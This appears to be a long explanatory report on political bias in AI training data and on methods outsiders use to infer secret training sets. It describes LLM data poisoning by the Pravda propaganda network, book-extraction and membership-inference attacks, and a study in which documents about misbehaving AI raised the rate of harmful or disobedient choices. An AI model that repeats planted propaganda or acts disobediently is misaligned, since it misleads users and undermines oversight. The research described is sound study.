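Some groups think the Pravda network is aimed at chatbots. Its websites, about 150 by one count and more than 190 by another, republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators counted more than 3.6 million of the network's articles in 2024 alone. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network appeared to target chatbots rather than individual readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some researchers call this "LLM grooming".

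The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. But NewsGuard's description of the strategy, quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests retrieval rather than training.

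Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims and collected 416 answers. Five per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

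The citations appeared in response to very specific claims that reputable outlets had barely covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such a gap a "data void" and think it explains the citations better than deliberate manipulation does. But planted articles would also be most likely to surface on subjects with few other pages, so the finding doesn't establish what the network intends. An article in Lawfare accepts both explanations, attributing some failures to widely laundered stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

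Both NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots' answers and did not count the network's pages in a training corpus. If all 3.6 million articles were in a corpus as large as Olmo 3's deduplicated web pool, they would make up about 0.04 per cent of its documents. Their share of the text on an obscure subject, such as a supposed laboratory in Armenia, could be far higher. More generally, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that material posted by third parties can survive data curation.

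Some developers already filter propaganda out of their training data. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained its TildeOpen model on 34 European languages and removed the Pravda network and other sites that EU rules ban. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Bergmanis and colleagues argue that Russian text on these subjects is one-sided because Russia punishes dissent, with up to 15 years in prison for opposing the war in Ukraine. The filter also removes any dissent in those topics, and they acknowledge that it may lose social and cultural nuance from sources such as forums. They haven't tested the model for political bias.

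### How much does state media vary by language?

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted pages from state media websites in FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. Its definition of state media includes both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
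|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Belarusian and Nynorsk have almost the same share of state media, but all of it in Nynorsk comes from outlets rated independent. Outlets rated "controlled" may be controlled by a country other than the one where people speak the language. For example, the ratings class the American agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled.

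State media accounts for only 1.0 per cent of pages in Russian and 0.2 per cent in Chinese, because both languages have so much other text online. The Chinese figure is an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found by matching text. The corpora and definitions differ, but counting state media websites also misses copied text and official phrasing on other sites, so these counts probably understate state media's reach in other languages too.

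In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The steepest rise began in late 2024, and Li, Haider and colleagues attribute it to independent publishers blocking crawlers. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages, so controlled outlets' share of all English pages rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent.

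Even so, one government can dominate English coverage of a particular dispute. Li, Haider and colleagues compared controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine, using 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. The numbers were much closer in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian.

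These differences make it hard to defend a claim that AI training text has one outlook worldwide. English web text leans towards the American left on several issues, while a large share of the Chinese text about China's leaders repeats the government's wording. An average over a multilingual corpus would hide the contrast, because English usually supplies the most text. A user who asks about Belarusian politics in Belarusian may get an answer shaped more by the small Belarusian part of the corpus than by that average.

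## Does the make-up of the data decide how a model answers political questions?

Most AI assistants lean left when they answer questions about American politics, and the English text in open training corpora also leans left. Filingeri and Meta treat the text as the cause. It may be, but developers change a model in many ways between pretraining and release, and any of those changes could affect its answers.

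### How current assistants answer

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then had ordinary Americans judge pairs of answers without saying which models had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 judgments by 10,007 people, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning.

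In 2026 the Washington Post asked six chatbots about contested issues and recorded whether each answer gave arguments from the left, the right or both. The Decoder reported the results in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
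| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its chatbot Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

How far left the models appear depends on whom they are compared with. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models the same questions that American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices had faced. On 46 survey questions for voters, every model came out on the Democratic side, and even the most conservative were close to the average "weak Democrat". On votes in Congress, the models mostly fell between the two parties.

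The role assigned in the prompt also affects the answers. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when told to act as a member of Congress and among the most liberal when told to act as a voter. Rewording the voter prompt changed the answers much less, with an average kappa of about 0.7 between the old and new answers.

Critics also object that many such tests force a choice between two options, while a model may answer differently in open conversation. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that a model may be responding to the premise in a loaded question, so a different answer doesn't always mean a different position on the policy. The Decoder objects to sorting answers into left and right at all, because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus.

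Rankings of companies also change from test to test. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, combined four tests and put two Gemini models at the most biased end of a list of 20. Westwood and colleagues' participants saw Gemini as the most neutral family, and the Post's test a year later also found it the most neutral. Grok leaned left more often than right in the Post's test. But when Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Studies using many different methods have found that most assistants lean left, so that is the result to explain, rather than any one company's score.

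### Three explanations

A model's political leaning may come from its pretraining text, since a model that learns to predict left-leaning text will produce it. It may also come from post-training, where developers and the people they hire choose which answers to reward. Those choices can have a political effect that nobody intended, for example if annotators prefer answers that fit the norms of their own workplace or social circle.

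The remaining explanation is accuracy. On some questions, the evidence supports a position that one side holds more often, such as the view that human activity is warming the climate. Training a model to be accurate would move it towards that side on those questions.

| Explanation | Base models | Different developers | Different languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Already lean left | Lean alike if they use similar web pages | Answers vary with the text in each language |
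| Post-training | Little or no lean | Differ with each company's choices | Similar, if the training carries over between languages |
| Accuracy | Weak lean, because they also learn to predict false statements | Lean alike on factual questions | The same factual answers in every language |

All three causes could operate at once, so the useful evidence concerns how much each contributes.

### Are base models neutral?

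In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave political tests to base models and assistants. Most assistants scored left of centre, while the base models scored near the centre. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports the same pattern. Taken at face value, these results mean that the pretraining text is not the source of the assistants' left lean.

Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and assistant versions of three models. On their scale, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on the 2022 survey questions and −2.53 on the 2024 ones.

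| Model | Shift to the left after post-training, 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The base models scored within about a point of voters who favoured neither party, except Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions. All three assistants scored close to strong Democrats. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training either creates this lean or greatly amplifies it.

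The trouble is that base models are bad at answering questions, and a bad answerer looks like a centrist. Suppose a base model has a lean of $s$, gives a meaningful answer a fraction $c$ of the time, and otherwise picks at random. If random answers average zero, its measured lean is

$c \times s$

A base model with a true lean of −2.75 that gave meaningful answers only 30 per cent of the time would score about −0.8. Post-training that only taught it to answer meaningfully would then look like a big shift to the left.

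Aldahoul and colleagues checked whether the models were choosing answers by position. They dropped a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever option came first. The other three usually gave the same answer when the options changed places. But a model that answered "support" to every question would also pass this check, and if about half the policies were left-wing, it would give a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, as the three base models did.

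Ceron and colleagues' method handles this problem better. They used 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and included a negated and a reversed version of each, so that a habit of agreeing would mostly cancel out. With paraphrases, 12 different instructions and 30 repeats, each statement produced 2,160 answers. They found that the Olmo 3 base model already took the same side as the finished assistant on the eight issues, though more weakly, and that its stance was statistically significant on six of them.

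Tests that let a base model write freely also tend to find a lean. For his 2025 report, Rozado had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He compared their wording with speeches in Congress, had GPT-4o mini classify the politics of the recommendations, and measured how positively the models wrote about 290 people. On all three measures, base models leaned mildly left and assistants leaned further. The same base models looked centrist on multiple-choice political tests. (The comparison of wording has a weakness that Rozado acknowledges: typical Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may just be more common in everyday English.)

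*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared how positively three base models and their assistant versions wrote about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. On neutral questions, the gap in Biden's favour was 0.127 in the base models and 0.184 in the assistants, so about two thirds of it existed before post-training. On questions about the negative side of each man's policies, the gap was 0.012 in the base models and 0.117 in the assistants, so almost all of it came from post-training. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024) had models write news articles and found a significant political shift only in the instruction-tuned models.

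Base models probably lean slightly left, and assistants lean further. Even a large shift during post-training wouldn't show that the developers' examples were slanted. Rozado notes that a lean from the pretraining text might only become visible once a model learns to answer questions, even if its examples were politically neutral. Olmo 3's example answers weren't neutral, though. Ceron and colleagues found that they take significantly stronger left-wing positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues.

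### What happens when researchers change the text?

Retraining a model on different text can isolate the effect of the data on its political answers, which comparing finished models can't do. The best-known early attempt is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023). They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, on six collections of similar size, which were left, centre and right text from news sites and from Reddit.

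They then tested the models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. RoBERTa filled the gap in "I ___ with this statement", and the researchers compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". Models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most changes were small, though, and using a larger amount of partisan text or more passes through it didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes.

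The training text also affected tasks other than answering opinion questions. After further training to detect false news, the left-leaning models were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning models did the opposite.

So training on political text can change how a model answers political questions, as the Llama 2 experiment with Chinese news also showed. Neither experiment shows how much the lean of an ordinary corpus matters, because both used concentrated political text at the end of training. In a typical web corpus, only about one document in twenty has a detectable lean.

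A small amount of post-training data can shift a model's political answers across many subjects. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 question-and-answer examples about economics, with either left-wing or right-wing answers. The model's answers on other subjects also shifted. Adding 200 examples of programming and how-to advice halved the average effect of the left-wing set, but the shift remained significant in all ten other subject areas. With the same addition, the effect of the right-wing set remained only in environment and science. The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 already leaned left, so right-wing training was easier to dilute.

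This result makes post-training data harder to audit. Economics examples alone could change a model's answers on abortion or immigration, so an auditor who finds few documents on those topics can't conclude that the data had no effect on the answers.

Developers can also change an assistant's political slant without changing its pretraining. Rozado's report includes two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which he fine-tuned on politically skewed text, and both showed the intended leaning. Westwood and colleagues found that instructing models to be neutral, with no extra training, made their answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

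### Do developers and languages differ?

If pretraining data explains a model's political lean, companies that train on much the same web text should produce similar models. Consistent with this, nearly all assistants lean left, including Arya and Grok, whose makers advertise them as alternatives. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their answers.

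The training text that GPT-5.5 and Gemini share doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 gave one-sided left-leaning answers more than ten times as often. Their corpora are secret and surely differ, but a gap that large more likely comes from how each company trained its assistant to handle contested questions. Grok's answers also suggest that company training matters. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Musk's public views, but leaned left on many other topics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted.

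Older models provide some evidence that training text affects how a model answers political questions. Feng and colleagues found that BERT and its relatives were more socially conservative than the GPT models. They suggest this is because much of BERT's training text came from books, and older books tend to be more conservative than modern web pages. This explanation is only a guess, because the two families also differ in design.

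The best support for the pretraining explanation comes from differences between languages. Waight and colleagues found that models were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, which a single worldview added in post-training wouldn't naturally cause. But earlier work that Ceron and colleagues cite found that changing a model's political lean in one language also changed its answers in others, so the effects of post-training can carry over between languages.

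### Is part of the lean just accuracy?

The accuracy explanation should apply most to questions with a factual answer and least to conflicts of values. The results by issue fit this only in part. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models were furthest left on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, and closer to the middle on gun control, immigration and taxes. Climate fits the explanation because it has a large factual component. Welfare fits less well, because how much a government should spend on it depends heavily on what people think they owe each other, which accurate information can't settle.

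The death penalty is more clearly a question of values. People can agree on the facts, such as whether executions deter murder, and still disagree about whether execution is just. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty in the Post's test. Most of the topics Westwood and colleagues used were also trade-offs between values, and readers from both parties still saw a slant.

Forum AI's results offer at most weak support for the accuracy explanation. Grok, the one chatbot whose biased answers mostly leaned right, made factual errors in nearly 52 per cent of its answers about elections, compared with nearly 36 per cent for the four chatbots together. With only four chatbots, this could easily be a coincidence or the result of something else about Grok. Accuracy probably explains some of the lean on subjects like climate, but it can't explain the lean on every issue.

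### Why a correlation can't settle the cause

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with both survey respondents and training data. It used 32 Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, a survey had already asked between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans whether they agreed with the ruling. In a case about limits on religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, 77.4 per cent of Republicans agreed with the Court, compared with 29 per cent of Democrats.

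The researchers then asked eight models about each case 30 times. They also searched five open training corpora by keyword and had Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the ruling, from 1 to 5. One version of Olmo had a correlation of 0.63 with Dolma, its pretraining corpus, and another had a correlation of 0.57. Both matched Dolma significantly better than any group of people.

With 32 cases, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80. The sample is larger than the eight issues behind Ceron and colleagues' average of 0.88, but the similarity between corpora is again a problem. Six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and another web corpus called OSCAR, whether or not they had trained on them. One of the six was GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. For Llama 3 70B, the correlation was 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with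 Democratic respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama also scored the documents, so any slant in its scoring could make the corpora look more like Llama itself.

A correlation also ignores the overall level of a model's lean. Let $t_i$ be the corpus's stance on issue $i$ and $m_i$ the model's, with positive numbers meaning left. If

$m_i = a + b\,t_i$

for any positive $b$, the correlation is exactly 1, whatever the value of $a$. Take a balanced corpus with stances of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 on three issues, and a model with stances of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The model is well to the left of the corpus on every issue, yet the two correlate perfectly. The text could therefore determine which issues a model is most left-wing about, while post-training adds a push to the left on all of them. The published correlations can't rule this out.

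Similar opinions in the corpus and the assistant may also have a common cause. For example, university graduates may write a large share of web text and also make up many of the annotators who judge the assistant's answers.

### A model that stops in 1930

In one sense, training text does decide what a model can answer. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931. According to its Hugging Face model card, the pretraining corpus has 260 billion tokens of English. The developers built the first instruction data from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias, letter-writing guides and poetry collections.

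In *The Ethereal Editor* (Henry, 2026), a security engineer describes asking the language model talkie how many planets there are. It answered nine, as confidently as a modern assistant that answered eight, and listed the asteroid Pallas as the newest. Astronomers classed Pallas as a planet for some decades after its discovery in 1802, so the model may have mixed sources from different periods.

A model like this can't take a position on net neutrality or Medicare, because neither existed in 1930. Its corpus doesn't necessarily determine the model's side on the questions it does cover. Writers before 1931 disagreed about tariffs, trade unions and votes for women, so the corpus contains arguments for several answers, and later training can favour some of them. Talkie's developers also used another language model to judge its answers during post-training, which may have introduced some modern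 preferences if that judge was a modern model.

### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of political text properly, researchers would train several models from scratch on the same non-political text, in the same order, and with the same total number of tokens. Only the political documents would differ, with some models getting mostly left-leaning documents and others mostly right-leaning ones, matched for topic, length, date and quality. Without the matching, the models might answer differently because one side had more news articles or longer essays.

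The researchers would test each base model, give all of them identical post-training, and test them again. Let $D$ be 1 for the left-heavy mixture and 0 for the right-heavy one, and let $P$ be 1 after post-training and 0 before it. The lean of the answers is then

$y = a + bD + cP + dDP$

Here $b$ is the effect of the text on a base model, and $b + d$ is the effect that remains in the assistant people use. If $b$ is large but $b + d$ is close to zero, post-training has erased the influence of the corpus. If $c$ is large, post-training moves even the right-heavy model. Training each version several times with different random starting values would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

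*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has already run a similar experiment with text about AI. It trained models on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in mid-training, varying the material about AI systems. On one set of test questions, the baseline model chose harmful or disobedient actions 45 per cent of the time. Adding invented documents about badly behaved AI, about 1 per cent of the tokens, raised this to 51 per cent. Adding a similar amount of documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9 per cent.

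Reversing the balance of left and right in Dolma 3 would mean swapping about 1.7 per cent of its documents, so a political effect might be large enough to detect. The effect could also be much weaker, because the invented documents described the behaviour that the test measured, while most political web pages deal with a policy only in passing.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains language models from scratch on different mixes of political text and compares their answers to political questions. Ceron and colleagues leave changing the data to future work. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) trained from scratch on carefully matched liberal and conservative text, with 69 million tokens on each side, but it used word2vec, an older method that represents each word as a list of numbers and can't answer questions. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness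 in Online Political Debates* (2026) sets out a comparison of models fine-tuned on Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's versions of the same 52,304 articles, which controls well for subject but changes the text only after pretraining. A first attempt at the full experiment could use models of about a billion parameters, the size that Li, Chen and colleagues trained from scratch with different amounts of 4chan text.

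## What can outsiders infer about a secret training set from the model?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let outsiders search their training text, so outsiders can't audit it the way Ceron and colleagues audited Dolma 3. Researchers instead test the finished model for traces of particular texts, study its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), or read what companies have told the courts. These methods can often show that a text was in the training data, but they are much worse at showing how much text of that kind there was. Claims that the data is one-sided or low-quality depend on that amount.

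### Memorisation

The simplest test gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, turned this into a measure of how much of a book a model has memorised. They used models whose parameters anyone can download, which makes it possible to calculate the probability of any continuation:

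1. Take 100 tokens from the book.
2. Give the model the first 50 and calculate the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.
3. Count those 50 tokens as memorised if the probability is at least 0.1 per cent.
4. Move ten characters along and repeat until the end of the book.

If $x_t$ is the token in place $t$, the probability is

$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$

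A model that gave every correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 90 per cent would produce the whole passage about 0.5 per cent of the time. To produce it 0.1 per cent of the time, the model would have to average about 87 per cent per token, which almost never happens with prose it hasn't seen.

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and other developers used for training. Most of the models had memorised little or none of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and effectively all of *1984*. Given six tokens from the first line of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. The researchers only had to add the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of each chapter.

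A fluent model might sometimes produce a predictable sentence it wasn't trained on, so the test needs control texts that can't have been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues used four books published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. In one of them, no passage had a probability above $10^{-13}$ per cent, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Books3 titles on Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books. In one title, Phi 4 could continue only a few widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech. So a model can continue a passage that appears in a book without having trained on the book.

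A long match, checked against controls, is strong evidence that the passage was somewhere in the training data. Failure to reproduce a text doesn't prove that it was absent. Meta's Llama models were trained on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, but Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4 per cent of that novel from any model they studied. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent when they gave it 800 tokens at a time instead of 50. Exact matching also misses some cases. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that models can sometimes produce nearly identical copies of works that nobody can extract word for word.

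Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they usually don't show token probabilities and their developers train them not to recite copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) still recovered long, nearly exact passages of books from four commercial models. Waight and colleagues used short continuations to show that commercial models had memorised phrases from Chinese state media.

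### Membership inference

Membership inference is meant to detect training text that the model can't reproduce. Training lowers the model's penalty on the text it is trained on, so an unusually low penalty is a sign that a text was in the training data. The basic score for a text $x$ is its average penalty per token, $\ell$, and the tester labels the text a "member" if the score is below some cut-off. But some texts are easy for a model to predict even if it wasn't trained on them. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by subtracting another model's penalty on the same text or by averaging only over the least likely tokens.

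The usual measure of success is the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of members the test finds against the share of non-members it wrongly flags, as the cut-off changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random member scores lower than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three members score 2.1, 2.8 and 3.3, and three non-members score 2.5, 3.0 and 3.6. The member scores lower in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

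Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five scores on the Pythia models, using text from the Pile, some of which the models had trained on and some of which the Pile's makers had held back. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the basic score had an AUC of 0.513 and the best had 0.558. Across seven sources and every model size, no score exceeded 0.6 except on computer code.

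Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. A large model is trained on most of its text only about once, so each document changes it very little. Documents outside the training set also share wording with documents in it. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in a held-back Wikipedia article also appeared in the training data.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but they used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members. That makes the labels reliable, but old and new articles also differ in subject and wording. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that only counted words and did not use the model at all. It identified 94.7 per cent of the members while flagging 5 per cent of the non-members, far better than the best real test on the same articles.

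In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues replaced the old articles with others from the same period that the model had not trained on. A leading membership score still picked these out as "members" with an AUC of 0.7, so it was detecting the articles' age. An auditor who compared a newspaper's 2020 articles with its 2026 articles could also mistake a difference in age for evidence of training.

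Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by taking a model partway through training. Developers shuffle the text before training starts, so the documents already used and those not yet used are alike in date, subject and style. The researchers tried six scores for telling the two groups apart on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and none did significantly better than guessing.

A much more expensive method does work to some extent. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained 128 reference models for each test, each on a random half of the same pool of C4 documents. About half of the reference models had therefore seen any given document. The test compares the target model's penalty $\ell$ on a document with the penalties in the two groups:

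$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{trained on } x)}{p(\ell \mid \text{not trained on } x)}$

A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training set. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that saw their training text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Repetition made detection easier. One model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

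Of the 1,000 documents that this test most strongly identified as members of the training set, 713 were. But a 90 per cent chance of reproducing even the most easily extracted of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 attempts. This is more evidence that a model's failure to recite a text doesn't show the text was absent. Most outside auditors couldn't use this method. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, and they knew the target model's design and the pool its text came from. Nobody outside OpenAI knows either of these things about its current models.

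Data from later training is easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for text used to fine-tune GPT-2. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 over six datasets. These methods could be useful for political audits, since Olmo 3's example answers lean further left than its pretraining text. But both methods compare the fine-tuned model with a reference model, ideally the same model before fine-tuning, and companies that sell closed assistants rarely release their base models. The auditor must also already have the suspected text.

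### Dataset inference

An author or publisher usually wants to know about a whole collection of texts, and many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Maini and colleagues call this dataset inference. Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained on her books:

1. She supplies passages from the published books and comparable passages that she has never published, such as drafts.
2. A trusted third party with access to the model's penalties splits each group in two.
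3. Using the first half of each group, the third party calculates many membership scores and fits a weighted sum of them that best separates published from unpublished text.
4. It applies the same weights to the second halves and tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain.

If the published passages score lower by $\delta$ standard deviations and there are $n$ passages in each group, the gap between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

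$z = \delta\sqrt{n/2}$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the AUC for a single passage is only about 0.53. Ten passages in each group give a $z$ of 0.22, which could easily occur by chance. A thousand in each group give a $z$ of 2.2, which would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

On a Pythia model, the method separated training text from held-back text in every part of the Pile at a significance level of 0.1, a lenient standard. It gave no false alarms when Maini and colleagues compared two sets of held-back text.

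The unpublished text has to resemble the published text in every way except membership in the training set. Drafts lack an editor's changes and may come from different years. Pooling adds up those differences too, so if the texts are badly matched, adding more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain. A newspaper that publishes nearly everything its reporters write may have nothing suitable to compare. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that needs only the model's answers, not its penalties, but this version can fail if the company trained on less than half of the collection.

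### What a tokenizer shows

Many companies publish their tokenizers, often so customers can estimate the cost of a request. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, and repeats this, typically tens of thousands of times. The published merges are listed in order, so they show which pair was most common at each step.

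Take a simplified case with only three pairs in contention, in a mixture of English and code:

| Pair (invented rates per 1,000 characters) | In English | In code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" then "h" | 30 | 6 |
| ";" then a line break | 0 | 40 |
| "i" then "n" | 20 | 12 |

If a share $a$ of the text is code, the three pairs occur $30 - 24a$, $40a$ and $20 - 8a$ times per 1,000 characters. Suppose the tokenizer merged "th" first, then the semicolon and line break, then "in". The first merge requires $30 - 24a \geq 40a$, so code is at most 47 per cent of the text. The second requires $40a \geq 20 - 8a$, so code is at least 42 per cent, which leaves a range of five percentage points.

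Hayase, Liu and colleagues did this in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), using thousands of merges and up to 116 kinds of text. Their sample text never exactly matches the text the tokenizer was trained on, so some of the inequalities conflict, and they use a program to find the mixture that violates them least. On tokenizers built from known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For five kinds of mostly English text (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points. They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers.

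| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | under 1% | under 1% | 15.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | – | 39.0% | 7.4% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% | 3.7% | 17.4% |
| Gemma | about 26% | 28.4% | 12.8% |

These are estimates of the text used to build the tokenizers, which may differ from the text used to train the models. Meta reported training the first Llama on 82 per cent web text and 4.5 per cent books. Hayase and colleagues estimate that its tokenizer was built from 11.3 per cent web text and 23.1 per cent books. They suggest that Meta built the tokenizer mainly from books because books use more standard vocabulary. Some developers also reuse other people's tokenizers. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, and early Olmo models used a tokenizer built from the Pile. Anthropic stopped publishing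 its tokenizer with Claude 3, so the Claude figures describe models that are long out of date.

### Spam in OpenAI's Chinese tokens

Most tokenizers don't merge across spaces, so an English token is usually a word or part of one. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a phrase that recurs often enough can become a single token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had experts label the roughly 1,600 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6 per cent, as "polluted": 459 were about online gambling, 219 were sexual, and the rest included phrases such as "free video" and "watch online". GPT-5 used the same vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens, and in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3's they made up only 0.17 per cent of the long tokens.

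This doesn't mean that nearly half of OpenAI's Chinese text was spam. Byte-pair encoding picks up phrases that are repeated word for word, and spammers repeat themselves this way while ordinary writers vary their wording. One news page in mC4, an open multilingual corpus, contained the name of a gambling game 67 times, at the top and bottom of otherwise normal text.

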